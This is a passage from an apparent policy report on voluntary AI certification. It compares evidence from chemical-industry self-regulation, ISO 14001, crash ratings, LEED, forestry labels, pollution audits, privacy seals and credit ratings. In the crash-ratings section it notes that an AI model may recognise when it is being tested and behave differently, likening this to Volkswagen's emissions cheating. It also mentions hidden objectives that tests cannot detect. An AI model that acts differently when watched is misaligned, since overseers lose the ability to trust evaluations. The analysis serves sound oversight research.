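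The model also assumes that the partner or the institution can always see cheating. That assumption fits alignment poorly, because a developer could secretly weaken a deception test. We calculate that punishing a cheat in one round out of five lowers its average speed only from 1.5 to 1.3, which is still faster than a safe developer. An institution would have to catch it in at least half the rounds to remove its lead. Han and colleagues find that cheats can persist when punishment is inefficient, and they suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation. That might take little effort, but someone would still have to discover the breach.

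The model leaves out harm to outsiders. If a disaster also caused harm to outsiders worth nine times the prize, safety would be better for society at risks above about 3 per cent rather than 33 per cent (again our calculation, ignoring the small per-round amounts). At risks between those figures, the freedom to refuse a commitment would protect developers that were endangering everyone else.

Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine maker can't collect its prize until the authorities approve the product, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy without approval. If governments might start requiring approval, influencing what the law will require gives a developer another reason to adopt safety practices voluntarily.

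### Self-regulation to forestall a law

Campaigning for a law takes time and money. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), an industry takes advantage of this by improving its practices just enough that consumers no longer find a campaign worthwhile.

To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose a law would give the public benefits worth 10 and campaigning for it would cost 4. If the industry voluntarily provides benefits worth 6, the law would add only 4, so nobody has a reason to campaign. The public is no worse off than with the law, which would also have left it with 6 after the cost of the campaign. But if campaigning costs 9, the industry can prevent the law by providing only 1.

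The key condition is therefore a credible threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals in response to a greater threat of regulation, measured by growth in the membership of conservation groups. This is evidence that firms respond to political pressure, although growing membership might also reflect customers who care more about pollution.

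The public also has to know what a voluntary scheme provides. If people believe it provides 6 when it provides 2, they don't campaign and end up 4 worse off. This seems a serious danger for alignment work, which outsiders can rarely see. A lax certificate could forestall a law as effectively as a rigorous one and cost less.

Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), cites Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry created after a toxic release from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The trade association required all its members to take part, and one of the programme's main aims was to avoid heavier government intervention. Lyon argues that the public is unlikely to lose from such programmes because dissatisfied activists can still campaign later. For AI, this argument depends on activists noticing problems before they cause irreversible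 damage.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. These results support an important step in the theory, that voluntary programmes reduce demand for laws, though a legislature may still act when people want a law somewhat less. They also suggest that an industry trying to prevent a law needs its weakest members to join, which gives it a reason to choose a standard they can easily meet.

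### A leader that commits before the rule

A company that expects a law to pass may still be able to weaken it. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two firms that sell products of different quality. According to an earlier version, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998), a minimum standard leads both firms to raise their quality. The gap between their products narrows, so they compete harder on price. Society as a whole gains, but the industry's profits fall.

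If the high-quality firm can fix its own quality before the regulator acts, the regulator chooses a weaker standard and society is worse off. One way to see why is to suppose that a stricter rule would cost 12, improve the weaker firm's product by an amount worth 10, and lead the better firm to make improvements worth another 5. A regulator that moves first adopts the rule, because 15 is more than 12. Once the better firm has committed to a design, the rule can only bring the 10, and the regulator no longer thinks it worthwhile. (These numbers are ours and simplify the model considerably.)

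To influence the rule, a firm has to make its choice before the rule is set, and the choice has to be hard to reverse. Lutz and colleagues therefore warn about long delays after a legislature has called for regulation. Alignment practices may give a leading developer less influence than a factory would, since a developer can quickly change its testing policy. A large investment in one method of testing or monitoring would be a more convincing commitment.

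### When a label weakens support for a rule

Voluntary labels can affect legislation even if their sponsors don't want to stop it. Heyes and Maxwell (2003), in *Private vs. Public Regulation*, imagine a world environmental organisation that proposes a minimum standard, while a campaign group offers a voluntary label. The more profit the industry would lose from the standard, the harder it fights and the less likely the standard is to pass. A label that is available only if the standard fails makes failure more attractive to the industry, so the industry resists the standard more.

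The worked example from the labelling models shows how this can happen. Suppose a rule required every firm to improve by 1, the level the strict label requires, and no firm left the market. Each firm could charge 0.5 more, and the average firm's costs would rise by 0.5. The lower-cost half of firms would gain 0.125 in total and the other half would lose the same amount, so the industry as a whole would have no reason to resist.

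Now suppose the strict label already exists. The low-cost firms earn their 0.125 from the label, so they would gain nothing more from the rule, while the high-cost firms would still lose 0.125. The industry as a whole therefore now opposes the rule, even though it would double total improvement from 0.50 to 1.

The label also has a benefit. If the regulator's proposal were defeated, the public would still have the label, so the regulator can risk a stricter proposal. Heyes and Maxwell find that the overall effect on society could be good or bad.

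Heyes and Maxwell are more optimistic about a label that can continue alongside the rule, certifying firms that go further. Fischer and Lyon summarise the published version as finding that the label and the rule together do better than either alone. Heyes and Maxwell give three reasons: the label helps if the rule passes, helps if it fails, and makes it more likely to pass by reducing the industry's opposition. The last reason doesn't hold in the worked example, because buyers there won't pay for any improvement beyond 1. A label above the rule would earn firms nothing, so the industry would still resist. Keeping the label alongside the rule reduces opposition more when customers will pay for practices well beyond the legal minimum.

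Governments can create the same problem with their own voluntary programmes. Lyon's Regulation article describes how the Clinton administration dropped an energy tax in 1993 after strong political resistance, then offered subsidies and voluntary programmes. An industry that expects these to replace a defeated tax has more reason to fight the next one. The voluntary programmes followed the tax's defeat in 1993, but this doesn't show that the prospect of them caused it.

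### Leaders that want strict rules

In the models so far, voluntary safety mostly leads to less regulation. But a company might want more regulation if it can meet a strict rule more cheaply than its rivals can. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) studies two firms that can use either a harmful technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. One firm can use the cleaner technology at a lower cost than the other. The government would require the cleaner technology if it knew compliance was cheap, but only the firms know the cost.

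The low-cost firm would profit from the rule whether compliance is cheap or expensive, so the government cannot rely on its assurances that compliance is cheap. The firm can make its claim more convincing by adopting the technology voluntarily and accepting a temporary loss. Suppose, again with our own numbers, that the rule would be worth $60 million to this firm. If early adoption costs $20 million when the technology is cheap and $80 million when it is expensive, the firm adopts early only in the cheap case, and the government can trust the signal. If early adoption costs only $50 million in the expensive case, the firm may adopt early then too, hoping to mislead the government. Denicolò finds that firms may exceed existing rules even when a stricter rule would make society worse off.

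Lyon describes DuPont's handling of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, in similar terms. DuPont was the world's largest producer, but its patents had expired and profit margins were low. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, it volunteered to stop production by 1999. Two years later governments tightened the Montreal Protocol from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out. DuPont benefited most because it was ahead in developing alternatives. Lyon thinks the environmental gains probably outweighed any loss of competition. But DuPont and the governments could both have been responding to the same scientific evidence, so the order of events doesn't prove that DuPont's offer changed the treaty.

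The key condition is that the rule burdens rivals more than the leader. In an extreme case, *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005) shows that a high enough standard can let a domestic firm with a cost advantage drive a foreign competitor out of the market. If a leading AI developer supports costly testing requirements for this reason, its support isn't evidence that the tests are good.

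A leader can also benefit from weak regulation. In De Bettignies and Robinson's model, firms profit from letting socially responsible employees correct social problems, and some lobby for bad rules because these leave more problems to correct. A developer that earns a premium for exceeding the law may have a similar reason to keep the legal minimum low.

### Telling the motives apart

In all of these cases a company does more than the law requires, so the voluntary practice alone doesn't reveal its motive. Clues include who took part, what happened to the law and what the companies asked for.

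| Explanation | Who acts voluntarily | Effect on the law | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling a law | Most or all of the industry | No law, or a later one | Companies cite their scheme as a reason not to legislate |
| Committing early | The leader | A weaker law | Officials soften a draft after the leader makes a costly, lasting choice |
| Label as a fallback | Firms that choose the label | More resistance to a law | Firms that accepted a proposed rule oppose it once the label exists |
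| Raising rivals' costs | The leader | A stricter law | The leader asks for strict rules and its rivals object |

The timing of overcompliance may not reveal the motive for it. Denicolò observes that firms often exceed existing rules shortly before governments tighten them, which fits the signalling explanation better than successful preemption. But the same pattern would appear if firms had tried and failed to prevent a law, or had prevented only a stricter one. Firms may also be preparing for a law they expect. Denicolò recounts that Lutz and colleagues found American firms exceeding existing standards before the appliance-efficiency law of 1987 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, but couldn't easily tell whether the firms were trying to influence the new rules or preparing for them.

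Drafts and lobbying records can help show whether developers support voluntary standards to preempt regulation or to raise rivals' costs. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic presented their planned standards authority as a substitute for legislation, that would suggest preemption. If they asked governments to make its requirements compulsory for smaller rivals, raising rivals' costs would be a better explanation. A developer's motives could also differ between practices. It might favour strict rules on deception tests that it already runs cheaply, but resist outside access to its models, which would burden it as much as anyone else.

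## Studies of voluntary certification in other industries

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme, provides some of the best evidence on whether such programmes change companies' behaviour. American factories have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987, so researchers could compare members with non-members without relying on the programme's own figures. No such record exists for alignment practices, and none of the studies in this section concerns alignment. They are useful mainly for showing which programme designs changed companies' behaviour when outsiders could measure the result.

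### Responsible Care without outside checks

The chemical industry's trade association required every member to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

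King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental program, with other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

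The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, which is the reverse of the usual selection effect. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had more to gain from joining, because membership made them harder to tell apart from clean ones and offered some protection if they were sued after an accident.

Relative to others in their sectors, Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, but this gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the program look like a success, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

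After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement in firms' total emissions rose by 11 or 12 percentage points among non-members, but by only 1 or 2 among members. The results for individual facilities are more favourable to the programme. The rate rose by 6 to 11 points at members' facilities, compared with 13 to 19 at the others.

The results don't support the idea that joining made a company clean up faster, but they also don't establish that it made companies worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it, a benefit that a comparison of members with non-members would count against the programme.

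Members of the chemical industry's programme seem to have benefited anyway. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the industry set it up, accidents at one company did less harm to the others. AI developers probably share a reputation too, since a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. That gives them a reason to want a joint scheme, though not necessarily a strict one.

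### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The programme has a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that participation prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran dealt with selection by using the regulatory pressure firms faced over pollution to predict which would join. This works if such pressure makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect accidents at its plants. That assumption is debatable, because a firm under pressure from pollution inspectors might also maintain its equipment better. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent if we apply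 the same baseline. But matching can't account for differences that the data don't record. The programme probably did reduce accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

One plausible reason the same codes would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine toxic releases mostly harm the neighbours. A company that already wants to avoid accidents will use advice on how to prevent them. If this is right, a voluntary AI scheme would do least to prevent failures that mainly harm people outside the company.

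### What outside certification added

Phillips, who managed Responsible Care for the trade association, reports that 87 per cent of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 per cent did by 2002. The law had caught up with the codes, which had hardly become weaker. Few outsiders recognised or supported the programme, and some were calling for independent oversight. The association therefore made outside certification compulsory for its members. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete it.

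This let researchers compare the change at member plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They also corrected for firms' decisions to join, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar design with 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

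The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking procedures rather than emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, explains that the certificate required companies to have processes for setting and reviewing environmental goals. The certificate didn't require a particular level of emissions, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a factory had a procedure for reducing pollution in a year when its pollution didn't fall.

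There are other possible reasons. According to Phillips, more than 60 per cent of members had already been through a voluntary peer review, so certification may have changed less for many of them than it seems. Serious accidents are also rare enough that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Even so, the two studies are discouraging for the idea that outside auditors can make up for a weak standard. A certificate for an AI developer's risk-management procedures would have much the same design.

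### ISO 14001

The evidence on ISO 14001 is more favourable, although it is also a standard for management systems. A facility has to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. It doesn't have to reduce its pollution to any particular level, or even show that it obeys the law more often than before.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities covered by clean-air rules, 151 of which held the ISO 14001 environmental management certificate by the end of 2001. The average facility was out of compliance with those rules for 11.4 per cent of the months in 2000 and 2001, or nearly three months in two years. Certification reduced this by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or a little under two months. The estimate is imprecise, and we calculate from its standard error that the data are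 consistent with a reduction of about 1 to 14 points.

Because facilities choose whether to seek certification, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each one was to do so, based on factors such as its size, past violations and inspections. They then used these estimates to adjust the comparison between certified and uncertified facilities. The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making certification more or less attractive. They defend this assumption by arguing that clean-air rules mostly specify equipment and record-keeping, not amounts of pollution. A dirty plant might still attract closer scrutiny, but they report that dropping the assumption doesn't change their results.

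Their measure is of limited use for judging a beyond-compliance certificate, because it only shows companies getting closer to the legal minimum, not exceeding it. Regular audits can help a plant that breaks rules through ignorance or disorganisation. An AI developer might similarly benefit from an auditor who notices that its staff skipped a deception test required by its own policy, but such an audit wouldn't help if the policy required too little.

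*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) also found, in a sample of over 3,000 facilities, that certified ones reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues describe a study by King and others that found no link between certification and lower emissions, and one by Toffel that found a reduction. They also warn that some early favourable studies relied on questionnaires, probably answered by the same managers who had chosen to seek certification.

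The effect of certification may depend on the company's size. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment and concluded that certification might reduce on-site pollution at large firms. They thought that reducing pollution from small firms, or pollution sent off site, would take other incentives or regulation. Off-site pollution matters because a company can improve its record at an audited site by moving pollution elsewhere. An AI developer could similarly certify its public models while using less carefully tested ones internally.

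### Crash ratings and the untested side

Car-safety ratings come closer to measuring the harm itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes grades. Euro NCAP, backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, gives them star ratings. Neither has to rely on a manufacturer's description of its safety procedures, and a manufacturer can't avoid a bad grade by declining to apply.

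Higher grades correspond to better protection in real crashes. The Institute found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found that cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars were about 30 per cent safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. Careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars, which would exaggerate both figures, though this matters less when the comparison is limited to people who have crashed.

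Technology and regulation were improving too, which makes it harder to show that the ratings caused manufacturers to build safer cars. A change in the Institute's tests provides unusually good evidence. In 2012 it began crashing the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass. The Institute later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side.

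The passenger's side, which the Institute didn't start rating until 2017, serves as a comparison group. Both sides of a car have the same manufacturer, safety culture and legal requirements, so the selection effect can't explain why one side is stronger. The rating evidently changed the design, but in many models only on the side that the Institute was testing.

By 2021 almost every new car earned a good rating in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's side-impact test, so the Institute introduced a version with a heavier barrier moving at 37 miles per hour instead of 31. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs it tested this way got a good rating. If the Institute had kept the old test, grades would have stayed high, but buyers couldn't have used them to tell which cars were safer in a more severe crash.

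Developers can tune an AI model to a published test in the same way, and a model, unlike a car's steel frame, may recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests were running. So an alignment certificate would need tests that developers haven't seen, as well as tests that get harder.

### LEED and the next tier

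LEED, the green-building label, awards points for features such as efficient lighting and access to public transport. Under its 2009 rules for new buildings, 40 points earned the basic certificate, 50 earned Silver, 60 Gold and 80 Platinum. Daniel Matisoff, Douglas Noonan and Anna Mazzolini found that certified buildings' scores clustered just above these cut-offs, with fewer than expected just below.

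The clustering of LEED scores at or just above the tier thresholds suggests that the label changes behaviour, because a builder with 58 points will often find two more to reach Gold. It also suggests that the change is small and that many builders stop once they reach the tier. The clustering can't show how many buildings would have scored far lower without LEED, or whether the last few points did much for the environment, since a builder will naturally choose the cheapest ones.

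Measured energy use is a better test. Guy Newsham and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council compared 100 certified buildings with similar conventional ones. On average, the certified buildings used 18 to 39 per cent less energy per unit of floor area, but around a third of them used more than their conventional counterparts. Buildings in higher tiers didn't reliably use less energy than those in lower tiers. The average savings may also have arisen because owners who cared about energy were more likely to seek certification.

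LEED mostly scores a building's design, before anyone knows how the building will perform. Similarly, a certificate for an AI developer's planned safeguards could be accurate when awarded but still poorly predict how the model behaves once millions of people are using it.

### How the timber market split

The rivalry between the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the American forest industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) inspired the economic models of competing labels, and it shows how a split market can develop. The FSC required third-party certification from the beginning. Its first American participants included the Menominee tribe in Wisconsin and Collins Pine, a family-owned timber company, both already known for careful forestry. Large industrial landowners such as International Paper and Weyerhaeuser mostly joined the SFI, because their trade association required its members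 to participate.

Companies thus sorted themselves roughly as the models predict. Because of this self-selection, comparing FSC forests with SFI forests in those years would have provided little evidence of what either label had changed.

The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) started weak but grew stronger. At first, companies reported on their own progress. The scheme then introduced optional outside audits, brought people from outside the industry onto its board and in 2007 became an organisation separate from the trade association. Unlike the chemical industry's association, the forest industry's association expelled members that failed to comply.

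Pressure from buyers probably contributed. In 1999, after a campaign by environmental activists, the retailer Home Depot promised to give preference to certified wood. A few large buyers like Home Depot could compare the two labels far more carefully than ordinary shoppers could, and critics could judge the SFI against the FSC's standard.

The FSC also changed its rules to allow its label on products that mixed certified wood with wood from other sources, which made the label practical for paper mills and furniture makers. The change brought in more companies but made the label's meaning less clear.

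The two schemes became more alike in how they check forests than in what they require. Both now use outside auditors, and some states, including Michigan and Wisconsin, have certified public forests to both standards. But more than twenty years after the split, buyers still had reason to treat the labels differently. The FSC remained stricter on some practices, such as the size of clear-cuts in certain regions, and LEED gave its credit for certified wood only to FSC products until 2016, when it opened a trial route for the SFI.

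This history gives some reason to hope that a weak AI certificate could improve if a stricter one exists and large customers compare the two. It is weaker evidence than the studies of chemical plants, because nobody can observe how the SFI would have developed without the FSC. The improvement also took more than a decade, while a frontier AI model may be obsolete in a few months.

### Security rules with weak and strong checks

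*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. Most of the regimes are compulsory, at least for companies that want government work, and all aim to protect data or physical assets. The cases have no comparison groups, so they can't be used to estimate effect sizes. They are most useful for showing what happened when someone finally checked whether companies were complying.

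Two regimes at first relied heavily on companies' own assessments. When the US health department began auditing organisations covered by its patient-data rules, it found widespread non-compliance, and many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors could attest to their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit of a sample of them found that some lacked multifactor authentication or protected sensitive information poorly. The Defense Department now requires outside assessments of many contractors.

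An outside check also has to be competent. The payment-card industry runs its own security standard and uses automated scans to check companies' networks for weaknesses. Independent researchers found that some scanners missed known vulnerabilities, and that companies with serious unresolved weaknesses had received certificates.

Electricity is the closest case to a voluntary industry scheme. The American power companies' industry group ran voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. The group asked for legal powers to enforce them, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Companies that followed the standards had good reason to want this, because power companies depend on one another to keep the grid running and a careless one can cause blackouts for its neighbours.

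Government control didn't guarantee good standards either. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities. The health department lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while reported incidents rose.

Mitch and colleagues conclude that companies are less likely to comply fully without independent verification. They reach no firm conclusion about which regime produces the best security, because there is too little data on how secure the companies are. But they expect a voluntary, industry-led certificate for AI security to achieve less than a government mandate, since it would have to keep its requirements lenient to attract members.

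### Which of these features frontier AI has

The more successful schemes tended to have several features in common, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed.

| Feature | Scheme with it | Scheme without it | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of outcomes | Crash ratings | Responsible Care | In part: outsiders can test what models do, but not reliably what they conceal |
| Outside checks | ISO 14001 | Early Responsible Care | In part: most rely on public information |
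| Expulsion or another penalty | Nuclear power | Responsible Care | No certificate to lose |
| Tests that tighten | Crash ratings | Responsible Care's codes | Tests change often, but no common pass mark rises with them |
| Buyers who bear the harm | Crash ratings, through insurers | Responsible Care's pollution codes | Only for failures that hurt customers |

Outside checks seem necessary but not enough. The security cases show how much companies miss or conceal when they assess themselves, yet adding auditors to Responsible Care made no measurable difference. Crash ratings changed car designs because the tests measured something close to the harm. This suggests that what an AI certificate checks matters at least as much as who awards it. Deciding what to check is also the harder problem, because no instrument detects hidden objectives the way a crash-test dummy records the forces that injure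 people.

Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders with inside access to a developer usually get it through individually negotiated contracts. They recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. They also recommend that findings expire when the conditions behind them change, which can happen within weeks, whereas Responsible Care's certificates lasted three years.

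The lack of penalties is perhaps the clearest gap. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where operators set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident. The scholar Joseph Rees judged that body highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It could report plants to the government regulator and did so twice, leading to a shutdown order in one case. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly describes effective programmes as using pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

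Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, which makes it easier for them to watch one another. But regulation left nuclear operators with little competition, so a plant that shut down for repairs didn't lose its customers to a rival. Nuclear operators also had a regulator that could close them. AI developers compete hard with one another, and in most places no authority could order a developer to stop if a certification scheme reported it for weak alignment practices.

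## Studies of certifiers: who pays them and whether their grades inflate

Responsible Care's outside auditors may have done honest work and still changed little, because the certificate covered only procedures. Other certifiers have measured the right thing but misreported the results. A certifier may be lenient with a client that pays its fees, and where several certifiers compete, clients can pick the most lenient. Even an accurate grade loses its meaning if the standard stays the same while the technology changes, or if companies learn to pass the test without improving what it is supposed to measure.

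The best evidence on these problems comes from certifiers of factories, websites and mortgage securities. None of it concerns alignment, but these certifiers all took money from the companies they were checking, as most proposed certifiers of AI developers would.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. But a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, and plants paid only about 24,000, so many auditors were evidently not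 taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system for two years. Each of these plants was given a randomly chosen auditor, whom a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

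Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a safe-looking number instead of measuring.

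The results for all pollutants together, worked out from the study's regression estimates, show how much the reform changed:

| Audit system | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

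About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

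The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's records suggest this was because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. For a voluntary AI certificate, this means more truthful auditing will change practice only if developers would mind losing the certificate.

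The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They expect the changes to depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee without improving the work if nobody checked it, and back-checks would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next contract. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

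### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold websites a seal meant to assure visitors that their personal information would be handled responsibly. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman. The company gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on test computers to check for spyware. By these tests, 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of uncertified sites.

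A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's counts, 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. A difference remained when the comparison covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. Edelman had no old measurements and judged past members by their later behaviour. The decline may be because visitors learn slowly, which lets later, worse members profit from the reputation that early members gave the seal. An AI certificate that first went to the most careful developers could be open to the same abuse.

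TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, since rejecting an applicant meant losing a fee. Some of its rules repeated existing duties, such as the legal requirement to let people unsubscribe from emails. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make some change first. That could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site might revise its privacy policy to get the seal and still be worse than average. SiteAdvisor also tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules for the seal did not restrict. The study is good evidence that the seal misled visitors, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on the sites.

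A competitor, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy, although these numbers are too small to show that its members were more trustworthy than uncertified sites. BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applications and later closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pool in slices called tranches, some of which were first in line for repayment. The banks paid rating agencies, mainly Moody's and S&P, to grade the risk of each tranche. Benmelech (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, reports that more than half of these securities rated by Moody's had its top grade, AAA. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been AAA. These figures alone don't prove that the grades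 were inflated, since a nationwide fall in house prices would have hurt honestly graded securities too.

One explanation is "rating shopping", in which an issuer approaches several agencies and uses the most favourable rating. Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded within a year, which is consistent with issuers discarding worse ratings. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that among collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are tranched pools of debt, AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. They note that the data behind the earlier result ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

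Shopping alone can't easily explain why securities with two top grades did worse than those with one. Griffin and colleagues think the agencies were also "catering", or bending their own standards to match a more lenient competitor. In the 716 CDOs for which they obtained both agencies' assumptions, the two estimates of default probability for the same deal differed by 30 per cent on average, yet in the wider market the agencies nearly always agreed on which tranches deserved AAA. When Moody's model allowed 10 per cent more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P approved about 7 per cent more than its own model allowed. In a similar comparison where S&P's model was the more lenient, Moody's added 3.5 per cent. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, which suggests that analysts weren't correcting the models with better information.

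Issuers also designed securities around the test. S&P gave them its rating software, and the manual explained how to identify "excess collateral", meaning assets that could be removed from a deal without lowering its grade. In the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, the underlying corporate loans had an average grade of about B, well below investment grade, but more than 70 per cent of the debt by value was rated AAA. Pooling can make some tranches much safer than the average loan. But when every issuer designs securities to meet only the minimum requirements of the same model, any mistake in that model affects all of them.

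Meanwhile, CDOs built from other structured securities shifted from a mixture of assets to mostly subprime and similar mortgages after 2003. The same grade could therefore mean something different than it had a few years earlier, even if no analyst had given in to a client.

### How AI certificates could inflate

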